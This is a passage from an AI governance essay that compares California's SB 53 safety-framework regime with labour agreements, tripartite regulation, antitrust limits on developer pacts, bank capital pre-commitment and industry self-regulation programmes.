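| Mixed worker | 30 on weekdays, 8 on Sunday | $1,070 | $1,064 | −$6 |
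| Student | 8 on Sunday | $320 | $224 | −$96 |

If the shop had 50 weekday workers and one student, the agreement would still fail, even though the total wage bill would rise and nearly everyone would gain. It would fail even if a majority voted for it, and even if the shop had not yet hired the student, as long as it was reasonably foreseeable that someone would work only on Sundays.

If the shop added an allowance of $10 a week for everybody, the mixed worker would be $4 ahead but the student would still be $86 behind. A promise to pay $41 an hour on Sundays would solve the problem, because the student would earn $328 and the mixed worker $1,168. The Commission can accept such a promise, called an undertaking, and approve the agreement on that basis. Since June 2023 it has also been able to amend the agreement itself after asking both sides for their views.

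Most of the test's effect comes through such changes. Of the 4,626 applications whose outcome Bray and Preston record for 2024, the Commission refused only 26, but it approved about 44 per cent with undertakings, amendments or both. In a sample of 200 agreements from 2023 and 2024, around 60 per cent of the undertakings dealt with the better-off-overall test, and the rest corrected other faults. Approval is also quick, taking a median of 16 days in 2023–24.

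Some comparisons are harder than the one in the table. An agreement may offer insurance or a better redundancy scheme in exchange for lower weekend rates, and the Commission has to decide what those benefits are worth to a particular worker. Employers' groups complain that the Commission still checks agreements line by line, and that its members reach different results on similar agreements.

### When bargaining fails

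Australian employers and unions can, within legal limits, hurt each other if they don't agree. *Address to the Australian Industry Group Conference* (Hatcher, 2023) gives the example of Svitzer, the country's dominant tugboat company. Svitzer and three maritime unions held 75 meetings over three years without reaching an agreement, while the unions repeatedly took industrial action. In November 2022 the company announced that it would lock out its tugboat crews at 17 ports. The Commission, of which Hatcher is president, suspended all industrial action for six months. One of its members then brought the parties to an agreement after 30 more conferences.

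Since June 2023 the Commission has also been able to end such a dispute by arbitration. Either side can ask it to declare the bargaining "intractable". The Commission can do so only if it has already tried to help, with the applicant taking part; there is no reasonable prospect of agreement otherwise; the declaration is reasonable given the views of those bargaining; and nine months have passed since the old agreement's expiry date or the start of bargaining, whichever is later. After making the declaration, the Commission decides the outstanding issues.

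The threat of arbitration may matter more than its use. By February 2025 the Commission had made nine declarations and only two final determinations, according to Bray and Preston. In the first case, the airline Virgin withdrew its application just before the hearing, apparently having reached an understanding with the engineers' union. The reviewers thought the numbers might mean the law was encouraging settlements, but considered it too early to tell. They were also unconvinced that a rule against arbitrated terms less favourable than the existing ones would push both sides to compromise, since it reduces what a union can lose by waiting.

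### Zombie agreements

Collective agreements usually have an expiry date but can continue to apply after it. Under Australia's 1904 act, an agreement continued past its term until one month after a party gave notice to end it, unless the agreement provided otherwise. This protects workers from losing their conditions while they negotiate a replacement. It also means an agreement can last a long time if nobody acts.

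When a new system of workplace law replaced the old one in 2009, Parliament let existing agreements stay in force until a new agreement replaced them or somebody successfully applied to the Commission to end them. Hatcher defines these "zombie agreements" as those made under the pre-2010 rules. They included individual contracts as well as collective agreements.

Many zombie agreements left workers with less than the current award provided. Earlier governments had applied weaker tests to them, and they often lacked the higher rates that awards set for weekend or evening work. The Commission had no power to end an agreement on its own initiative, so a worker had to apply, and many workers did not know how. The labour department estimated that zombie agreements covered between 300,000 and 450,000 employees in 2019. Nobody could give an exact number because no single agency held all the records.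 The Commission had no records of the individual contracts, which another authority had approved, and its records of collective agreements from 2006 to 2009 were incomplete.

Parliament decided in 2022 to end all the remaining agreements on 6 December 2023. The government said that workers would gain better conditions and that employers who paid award rates would no longer have to compete with businesses that employed people on cheaper terms. The Commission could extend an agreement for up to four years at a time, for example if its workers were likely to be better off than under the award or if the parties were negotiating a replacement. By the end of 2024 it had received 514 applications for extensions and granted 239.

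In the same act, Parliament made it harder for employers to cancel other agreements after their expiry date, because some employers had threatened to do so to pressure workers during bargaining. So lawmakers objected to old agreements only when they continued below the public minimum without a fresh check.

The newer system has a milder form of the same problem. The Commission compares an agreement with the award at the time of approval, but the award can improve afterwards. An employer, worker or union can ask for a reconsideration if people later work in patterns that the Commission did not take into account. The United Workers Union told the review that a rise in the award should also be a ground for reconsideration. The Commission received only three requests in the first two financial years. It dismissed two, and the applicant withdrew the third.

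### Five features and SB 53

Five features of the labour systems affect the quality of the agreed text, though no system had all five from the start.

| Feature | In labour law | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed parties | Employer and workers must both accept the text and any change to it | Missing. The developer writes and amends its framework alone |
| Public floor | Australian awards set minimum pay and conditions | Missing, apart from a list of ten matters to cover |
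| Approval test | Australia's Commission checks consent and content before an agreement takes effect | Missing |
| Arbitration on deadlock | A court or tribunal sets the terms if the parties cannot agree | Missing |
| Extension | Germany's labour ministry can bind firms that did not sign | Missing. One developer's terms never bind another |

New York's amended RAISE Act lacks the same five. Both laws do apply to every large developer, so none can avoid them by refusing to sign, the way a German employer can avoid an ordinary collective agreement by staying out of it. But a company with weak promises can still compete with one that has costly safeguards.

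The state's role under SB 53 is most like that of New Zealand's Supreme Court office in 1894, which received agreements without judging their content. New Zealand could leave the content alone with some confidence because the workers had accepted the wages through their union, and could go to arbitration if the employer offered too little. Under SB 53, nobody outside the company has to accept its safety framework. Australia's experience suggests that even a second party's signature is weak evidence that the terms are adequate when the employer can choose who signs, so the Commission now checks who voted as well as what they voted for.

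A legislature could add a minimum standard and an approval test to a law like SB 53 even if no one bargained with the developers. The test would be harder to apply than Australia's, which compares an agreement with a published award, mostly in dollars. A regulator would first need a written minimum for AI safety, and would then have to decide which safeguards a developer could trade for others. Australia's test requires every worker to gain, and an AI law could similarly require a framework to meet the minimum for each kind of risk separately, because a better defence against cyberattacks does not protect anyone from a biological weapon. The regulator would also need to check the framework again whenever the minimum rose or the developer's models became much more capable. Otherwise the framework could stay in force after it had become inadequate, as the zombie agreements did.

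Arbitration and extension are harder to copy. Arbitration resolves deadlocks, which can arise only if a second party can refuse the developer's terms. A ministry could in principle extend one company's framework to the whole industry, but unless a union or similar body had negotiated the terms, that company would be writing the rules for its competitors.

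## Who negotiates against the developer

Unlike a collective agreement, a safety framework needs no second party's consent. The main objection to the comparison with labour law starts from this difference:

1. A registrar can leave an agreement's content to the parties because each guards its own interest and can refuse poor terms.
2. The people whom frontier AI endangers take no part in writing a safety framework.
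3. A registrar of safety frameworks therefore cannot rely on a bargain to make the content good enough.

If the argument is right, the state can either judge the content itself or find a counterparty with opposing interests to negotiate with the developer.

### Whether a bargain protects the people it covers

Even in labour law, a bargain protects workers only if the negotiator looks after all of them. In 2015 Australia's Fair Work Commission approved an agreement between the supermarket chain Coles and the main shop workers' union, covering about 77,000 people. It paid more than the award at ordinary times but less at night and on weekends. Duncan Hart, a Coles employee in Brisbane, and the meat workers' union appealed. In May 2016 a full bench found that the agreement failed the better-off-overall test because some part-time and casual staff who worked mainly nights and weekends would be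 worse off. Coles declined to give the undertakings that would have saved the agreement and went back to its 2011 agreement, which critics attacked on similar grounds.

The union at Coles had the members, money and experience to bargain seriously, but it still accepted terms that left some workers worse off. A registrar who only filed agreements would have let those terms stand. A body that bargained with AI developers for the public might similarly accept weaker protection against an unlikely disaster in return for cheaper services, and most of the people it represented might approve.

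In workplace safety, the part of labour law closest in subject to AI safety, legislatures also set many of the rules themselves instead of leaving them to employers and unions to negotiate. Britain and the United States both have safety laws that no union can waive, partly because workers may accept danger for money and partly because accidents can hurt outsiders.

### Who could stand in for the public

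A developer's staff and owners would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so their interests partly align with the public's, but they would bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose that delaying a release by a month costs the developer $500 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected benefit of the delay to the world is $1 billion. If the developer could lose at most its own value, say $100 billion, its expected benefit is only $100 million, less than the delay costs, so it would do better to release the model on time. These figures are invented, and a developer may care about more than money, but it needs a counterparty for cases like this one.

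A useful counterparty has to care about the risk, know enough to judge the terms, and have something to withhold if the terms are poor. Five candidates have some of these qualities.

| Candidate | What it could withhold | What it would probably bargain for | What it would probably neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Permission to release, if the law requires it; exemptions and contracts | The aims of its statute and its government | Harm to people abroad |
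| Employees | Scarce skills | Time and computing power for safety research, protection for whistleblowers | Measures that would sharply cut the value of their shares |
| Public-interest group | Very little today; a settlement, if it had the right to sue | Stricter thresholds, more disclosure | The cost of delay |
| Insurer | Cover | Precautions that reduce claims | Losses above the policy limit |
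| Large customer | Its business | Reliability, data security, agents that stay within their instructions | Harm to people outside the contract |

The regulator is the obvious choice, since an elected government can claim to speak for the public. But it can refuse poor terms only if the law lets it block a release or reject a framework, which amounts to an adequacy review. Without that power, it can only offer developers benefits in exchange for commitments. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes such an exchange. Developers would receive antitrust protection when they cooperate on safety and on preventing model theft. In return, they would commit to a schedule for publishing the weights of capable models, each after an independent risk evaluation. The think tank wants more competition in AI and an American alternative to Chinese models. Those may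 be good aims, but nobody can recall published weights, and a government that bargains for several things at once may accept less safety to get the others.

Employees know far more about the models than officials do, and developers compete hard to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his company asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He stands to gain from telling the story this way, but the mechanism is plausible.

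Employees have also used their leverage for other ends. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose duty was to the company's mission, not its investors, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, many of whom held shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. US labour law would not help much either, because it obliges employers to bargain only over wages, hours and working conditions. A company could probably refuse to bargain over the threshold at which it withholds a model.

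In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Some wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But the letter made no demand of the signatories' employers, and some of those employers signed it too, including Amodei, several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). It was therefore a joint petition by management and staff rather than a negotiation between them.

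Insurers have money at stake, but only up to a limit. Mark Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers in America offers policies of just $500 million, with the government providing a further tier above that. An insurer with a $500 million limit would pay the same for a $1 billion disaster as for one a hundred times larger, so it has no financial reason to bargain for safeguards against the larger one. Thomas adds that after decades of failure, cyber insurers have recently made their clients safer, mainly by getting them to adopt old precautions such as prompt software updates. Insurers might therefore be good at enforcing basic security for model weights, but much worse at judging whether a new model could escape control.

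Large customers can ask for audits and take their business elsewhere. A bank would bargain hard over an agent that might break into other systems, but it has little reason to pay for a filter against biological weapons and may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Some customers object to caution itself. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind those services over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They said the agreement would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

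### Tripartism

Public-interest groups are more likely than insurers or customers to care about harm to strangers, but they lack information and power. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, it had neither the company's internal records nor the right to sue. To remedy this kind of weakness, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism" in a 1991 article and a 1992 book. It would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

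*Responsive regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) bases its case on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A firm can comply or evade, and a regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. Both do better with compliance and flexibility than with evasion and strict enforcement. In a single encounter, though, the firm gains by evading a flexible regulator, and the regulator gains by enforcing strictly against a compliant firm. Each expects this of the other, so they end up with evasion and strict enforcement. If they keep meeting, each can answer the other's last move in kind, and cooperation can last.

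An invented example shows why a firm might want to capture its regulator. Suppose the firm earns 3 in each round of cooperation, 5 when it evades a flexible regulator, and 1 when both sides are hostile. Over ten rounds, cooperation earns it 30. If it evades from the start and the regulator retaliates from the second round, it earns 14. But a captured regulator never retaliates, so evasion earns 50. The firm would spend up to 20, the difference between 50 and 30, to capture the regulator.

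If capturing the regulator gains the firm 20 and costs 12, the firm comes out 8 ahead. If a group that sees the same evidence can also prosecute, capturing the regulator alone is useless because the group will retaliate in its place. If the group also costs 12, capturing both costs 24 and the firm does better by complying. If the group costs only 5, however, the total is 17 and capture is profitable again. To address this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, so that a rival can replace a group that has become lenient. With three such groups at 5 each, the firm would have to spend 27 to capture them and the regulator.

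Their analysis also implies that some capture is desirable. In the earlier example, a developer left out a promised monitoring system and offered its model only to laboratories it had checked. A lenient regulator might overlook that breach, and everyone might be safer. A group that sued over every departure from the text would prevent such leniency, so it matters which group is chosen as well as what powers it has.

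*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the influence of interest groups seriously enough. The objection is serious for AI because few groups can assess a frontier model, and those that test models usually need the developer's cooperation. A developer can therefore easily pressure such a group by threatening to withdraw access. A legal right of access would make this harder.

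In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. This provides part of what tripartism requires. The evaluators could learn a great deal, but the commitment gives them no right to prosecute the company or veto its framework.

### Rules negotiated with the people they affect

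The United States has tried a milder form of three-sided bargaining called negotiated rulemaking, which Congress endorsed by statute in 1990. An agency brings the affected interests together to agree on a draft rule before the usual public consultation. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes support for the practice from both political parties, and doubts about whether it saves time or prevents lawsuits.

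Cary Coglianese (1997) tested those two promises in *Assessing Consensus*. At the Environmental Protection Agency, which had used the procedure more than most agencies, negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, about the same as comparable ordinary rules. Opponents had challenged six of its twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation could create new disputes. Participants may disagree, for example, over who deserved a seat or what exactly they had agreed.

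Philip Harter, an early champion of negotiated rulemaking, disputed the findings. He argued that Coglianese had measured some of the negotiations wrongly and that several of the lawsuits had little to do with what the parties had agreed. Twelve rules are also a small sample, and agencies may have chosen unusual subjects for negotiation. The study did not measure whether negotiated rules protected people better, which matters most for AI. Still, it weakens the claim that a regulator can expect faster rulemaking or fewer lawsuits if it negotiates with everyone affected.

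### The American industry codes of 1933 to 1935

Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, trade associations drafted codes of fair competition for their own industries. President Roosevelt could approve a code if he found that the association was representative and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small firms. An approved code bound the whole industry, including firms outside the association, and the antitrust laws did not apply to conduct that followed it. The government approved more than 500 codes in under two years.

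Each code had to include minimum wages, maximum hours and a right for workers to organise. Many also limited price-cutting or production. The cotton textile code, for instance, limited most mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. Advisory boards represented labour and consumers when officials negotiated the codes, but the consumers' board had little power. A review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported in 1934 that large firms dominated many codes at the expense of small ones. The officials in charge denied this.

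Economists have since found signs of cartel behaviour. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004) estimated that New Deal policies of this kind, including later ones that strengthened unions, explained about 60 per cent of the gap between output and its earlier trend. Gauti Eggertsson (2012) argued instead that higher prices helped the recovery by ending expectations of deflation. Effects also varied by industry, since many firms ignored their codes by 1934. It is harder to dispute that industries used a law meant for national recovery to restrain their own competition. The President's power to reject a code did not prevent this, partly because officials had to process hundreds of long documents that the industries understood better than they did.

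In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The government had prosecuted the owners of a Brooklyn slaughterhouse under the live poultry code over wages and hours and for selling an unfit chicken. The court held that Congress had unconstitutionally given the President power to make law with almost no standards to guide him, and that Congress could not give that power to trade associations either. It also held that Congress had exceeded its authority over trade between states.

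A register in which each developer binds only itself avoids most of this problem, which remains if the regulator extends an agreement to developers that did not sign it. If an American regulator made an agreement between OpenAI and Google binding on a smaller rival, the rival could argue that its competitors were making law for it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a coal law that let a majority of producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Thomas proposes an industry-run body with compulsory membership, and for this reason gives a supervising agency the final say over the body's rules.

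### Developers bargaining with one another

Competing developers have some reason to bargain over safety. A company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each might accept a limit if the others did too. Each would also have a reason to watch its rivals for cheating. But they all gain from weak obligations, so the bargain would protect the public only where the developers' interests coincide with the public's. As in the textile code, a shared limit can also raise prices and keep newcomers out.

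Such bargains may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition law that bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example of the per se category. Nicholas Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause could fall into this category.

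Suppose two developers agree to use the same test of whether their models can help with biological weapons. That sets a common standard and leaves them free to compete on everything else, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If they instead agree that neither will train a larger model before January, they have restricted what they will sell. The second agreement might prevent more harm, but it carries much more legal risk.

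Felstead applies this reasoning to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact to pause is the riskiest version. Separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's product. Commitments, monitoring and penalties for leaving would make the pact work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

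A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger public safety. The court held that the society could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Felstead allows that judges might treat a narrow pause over a catastrophic risk more leniently, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it about possible years of litigation and triple damages.

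The lawsuit by the four subscribers relies on the companies' own public statements. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on standards and pace, and said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and cite no internal documents. The plaintiffs must first show that the companies agreed to do something, which is hard because several chief executives can publicly endorse the same idea without any such agreement.

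American antitrust officials have shown little interest in a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was more welcoming and offered developers a meeting about specific concerns, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement reassuring companies that share technical information about cyber threats. That statement may cover a warning about a newly discovered attack, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on release dates.

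Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Guidance would make federal action less likely, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Official opinions on particular plans often take months, as Just Security notes, which is too slow for an urgent safety problem.

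Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restrictions are indispensable and leave substantial competition. Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners thinks developers could lawfully discuss common safety standards if they do not obstruct new entrants. Limits on output or innovation would be harder to defend.

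Such discussions can also produce less safety than competition would. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had held legitimate technical talks about cleaning diesel exhaust, but they also reached an understanding not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on common safeguards could similarly agree, openly or not, not to exceed them.

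Registration alone would not make a pact between developers lawful. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets some American joint ventures limit their exposure to damages by filing a notice with the government, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that it gives only partial protection. Unions had a similar problem, because American courts applied the Sherman Act to them until Congress wrote exemptions. A legislature that wanted developers to bargain over the pace of development would have to exempt them too, and would then need to stop them from using the exemption as the industries of 1933 did.

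Felstead prefers a statute that obliges developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. By November 2026 Amodei was also proposing legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a duty would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it would do so by deciding in law what the developers would otherwise have negotiated.

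## Whether enforcing a promise makes developers promise less

A developer that writes its own safety framework decides how much to promise. If the state fines companies for breaking their frameworks, every precise commitment exposes the company to a fine, and a cautious lawyer will advise it to make fewer of them. The regulator could end up enforcing only promises that companies were unlikely to break anyway. This objection applies to SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well as to a full register, and a simple calculation shows when it holds.

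### The cost of a promise

Suppose a developer promises to run a set of safety tests on every update to its models before release. The promise is worth B dollars a year to the company, because it reassures customers, helps with recruitment and gives the company something to show a court if anyone accuses it of carelessness. The tests cost C dollars a year to run. Once the state enforces the promise, the company also faces an expected penalty:

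expected penalty = occasions × chance of a miss × chance of detection × fine

Suppose the developer issues 50 updates a year and misses the tests on 10 per cent of them because staff are rushed or a tool fails. The state discovers half of the misses and fines the company $1 million for each, the most that SB 53 allows. The expected penalty is 50 × 0.10 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $2.5 million a year. The developer will continue to make the promise only if B is greater than C plus $2.5 million.

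The developer has options besides keeping the promise as it is or deleting it. It could spend another $1 million a year on testing, which would cut its misses to 2 per cent and the expected penalty to $0.5 million. It could also promise to test updates "where appropriate", test only half of them and never be in breach. The table compares these options, using invented amounts in millions of dollars a year.

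| What the developer does | Benefit | Running cost | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise promise, no enforcement | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Precise promise, enforced, ordinary care | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Precise promise, enforced, extra care | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Vague promise | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| No promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without enforcement, the developer does best with the precise promise and tests 45 of its 50 updates. If the regulator fines broken promises, the developer does best with the vague promise and tests only 25, which leaves the public worse off.

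That result depends on the vague promise being worth $2 million. If customers, investors and recruits read frameworks closely and valued vague wording at less than $1 million, the developer would do better to keep the precise promise and take extra care, testing 49 updates. A public register could help by making it easier to compare companies' wording.

Enforcement also removes promises that companies never meant to keep. A developer that promised the tests and ran none would face an expected penalty of $25 million, ten times that of the careless but honest company. If it deletes the promise, nobody is less safe, and customers are better informed. So a framework can get shorter after enforcement begins without safety having declined.

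SB 53 requires a large developer to address ten matters, so its main way to promise less is to write vaguely. It can also amend its text at any time.

### What a floor changes

Suppose a law requires every developer to test every update. The developer can no longer choose the vague promise or no promise. Ordinary care costs it $3.5 million a year, including expected fines, and extra care costs $2.5 million, so it takes extra care. The value of the promise to customers no longer affects the decision, because the developer has to run the tests whether or not anyone rewards it.

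A developer can still reduce the number of occasions on which it could be penalised. Combining its 50 updates into 25 larger ones would halve the expected penalty, though customers might then wait longer for a repair to a security flaw. A floor also doesn't stop liability from discouraging promises above it. A developer considering tests by an outside laboratory still has to decide whether promising them is worth the extra liability, and may offer only the minimum.

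The size of the fine matters with or without a floor. If the state detects half of all breaches and fines each one $1 million, a company that cares only about money will take a precaution only when it costs less than $500,000 each time. That is more than many tests cost, but far less than a developer would lose by holding back a valuable model for a month.

### Banks that name their own limit

Economists have designed a penalty that discourages weak promises. Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and regulators normally set the minimum. In *A pre-commitment approach to capital requirements for market risk*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1995) proposed letting each bank choose how much capital to hold against losses on its trading in financial markets. The Federal Reserve asked the public to comment on the idea in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995).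 A bank would commit to keeping its total trading losses over the next three or six months below the amount it had chosen. If it lost more, it would face a fine, a higher capital requirement or limits on its trading.

The regulator could influence the bank's choice of commitment without setting it. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of losing more than $50 million in a quarter and a 1 per cent chance of losing more than $100 million. Raising its commitment from $50 million to $100 million would mean holding an extra $50 million of capital, at a cost of $1 million a quarter, but would reduce its chance of a fine by four percentage points. That is worthwhile if the fine is above $25 million, so a regulator that wanted the more cautious commitment would set the fine above that figure. It would not have to check the bank's risk model, which is difficult because extreme losses are too rare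 to provide much data.

Under the scheme, a bank that sets aside too little capital is more likely to pay a fine, because an ordinary run of losses will exceed its limit. Setting a very high limit wouldn't help the bank either, because it would have to hold that much capital. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that promises few safeguards is less likely to pay a fine, because it has less to violate.

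A similar scheme for AI would need a measurable harm and a cost for tolerating more of it. For example, a developer might promise that outside testers would find no more than a certain number of successful attacks on its filter in a quarter. The developer would choose the number, pay a fee that rose with it, and pay a fine if the testers found more. This could work for frequent, countable failures, but the regulator would have nothing to count before a catastrophe that happens once, if ever.

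The Federal Reserve itself raised several problems with the scheme. A penalty influences a bank only if the bank expects to survive to pay it, so the scheme might have to exclude banks with little capital. The regulator would need a right to suspend penalties in a general market crisis, but banks that expected a waiver would have less reason to be careful. Publishing the commitments could add pressure from investors, but it could also mislead them, because a bank that set aside a lot of capital might look as if it were taking large risks.

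Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, objected that the scheme treats a bank as one person. Shareholders pay the fine, but managers and traders choose the risks, and the bank usually cannot make them pay for a loss. If managers and traders care only about money, shareholders can write contracts that align their interests with the bank's. A trader who also wants to become a star may still gamble. Shareholders could restrain that trader only by giving up some profitable trades, so they would do so less than the regulator would like.

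This problem seems at least as serious in an AI company, where researchers may care more about being first to build something than about a fine their employer pays. Daripa and Varotto suggest putting a bank on probation after a breach. The regulator would apply its own rigid formula for a fixed period before letting the bank set its limit again, so a manager who values that freedom would have a reason to avoid a breach. An AI regulator could likewise suspend a developer's right to write its own commitments for a year after a serious breach, if the regulator had its own rules to apply in the meantime.

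Bank regulators did not adopt pre-commitment. They let banks calculate trading risk with their own models under parameters the regulators set, and later allowed internal models for ordinary loans too.

### What happened when banks measured their own risks

Bank lending shows what can go wrong when a company's own assessment determines how much protection it must pay for. Germany introduced Basel II, an international banking standard, in 2007. Large banks could then use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

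Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so a firm might have a loan under the new rules from one bank and a loan under the old rules from another. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this to compare how different banks rated the same firm in the same year. Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimates affected their capital requirements. If the banks had used actual default rates, the capital required for loans under the new rules would have been €34.7 billion (76 per cent) higher.

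The pattern is hard to explain as honest forecasting error. The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The underestimates were also largest where a bank had the most to gain from them, for example because it was short of capital. Behn and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible, and they did not weigh the harm against the benefits of the extra lending that followed.

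The banks evaded their commitment without asking for a weaker rule, unlike in the calculation above. They followed a rule whose requirements depended on their own measurements, and the measurements came out low. An if-then commitment has the same weakness, because whether the developer must apply costly safeguards depends on its own tests. The developer can keep a demanding promise without paying for those safeguards if its tests are too weak to show that its model has reached the threshold. METR found that five of twelve frameworks contained no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. A regulator's approval may not solve the problem, since German supervisors had approved the banks' models.

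### What happened when nobody enforced the promise

American chemical companies provide evidence about promises without penalties. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the industry fell sharply. In 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but specified no pollution levels. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had expelled no member for failing to comply.

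In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether joining the programme made companies pollute less. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and type. They found that companies with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

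The second finding is less certain, because members no longer improved significantly more slowly once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They therefore warned against asserting strongly that Responsible Care did harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so chemical companies were capable of improving.

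The Responsible Care programme produced weak promises even without enforcement, which suggests that enforcement is not the main reason promises are weak. Its codes were long, but the companies chose the targets that mattered, and membership may have helped poor performers look respectable. King and Lenox contrast it with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute was backed by a federal regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

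Andrew King, the study's co-author, later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes tend to combine outside pressure with clear and impartial checks on compliance. Responsible Care moved in that direction when the trade association began requiring members to have an outsider verify their management systems, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

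### What happened when the state required a plan

Some laws, including SB 53, require a company to plan for safety but let it decide much of what the plan contains. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. Regulators usually tell a company which equipment or methods to use, or set a result it must achieve. Under management-based regulation, they instead require the company to analyse its own risks, write procedures for controlling them and check that the procedures work. Coglianese and Lazer expect this to work best when companies differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results. Both conditions apply to frontier AI.

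Such laws vary in how much they let the company decide. American meat processors, for instance, must identify every point in production where they can control contamination, set a limit at each point and record whether they stay within it. They choose the limits and don't need approval in advance. But inspectors can later find the plan inadequate, and they can find a company in violation for shipping contaminated meat even if it followed its plan. Californian officials have neither of these powers over an AI developer's framework.

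The best evidence that management-based regulation can work comes from pollution-prevention laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. Massachusetts's law, for example, required manufacturers to draw up plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but set no limit on emissions. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws and found larger falls in toxic releases at the plants that had to plan. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted their programmes and also found that the programmes affected pollution.

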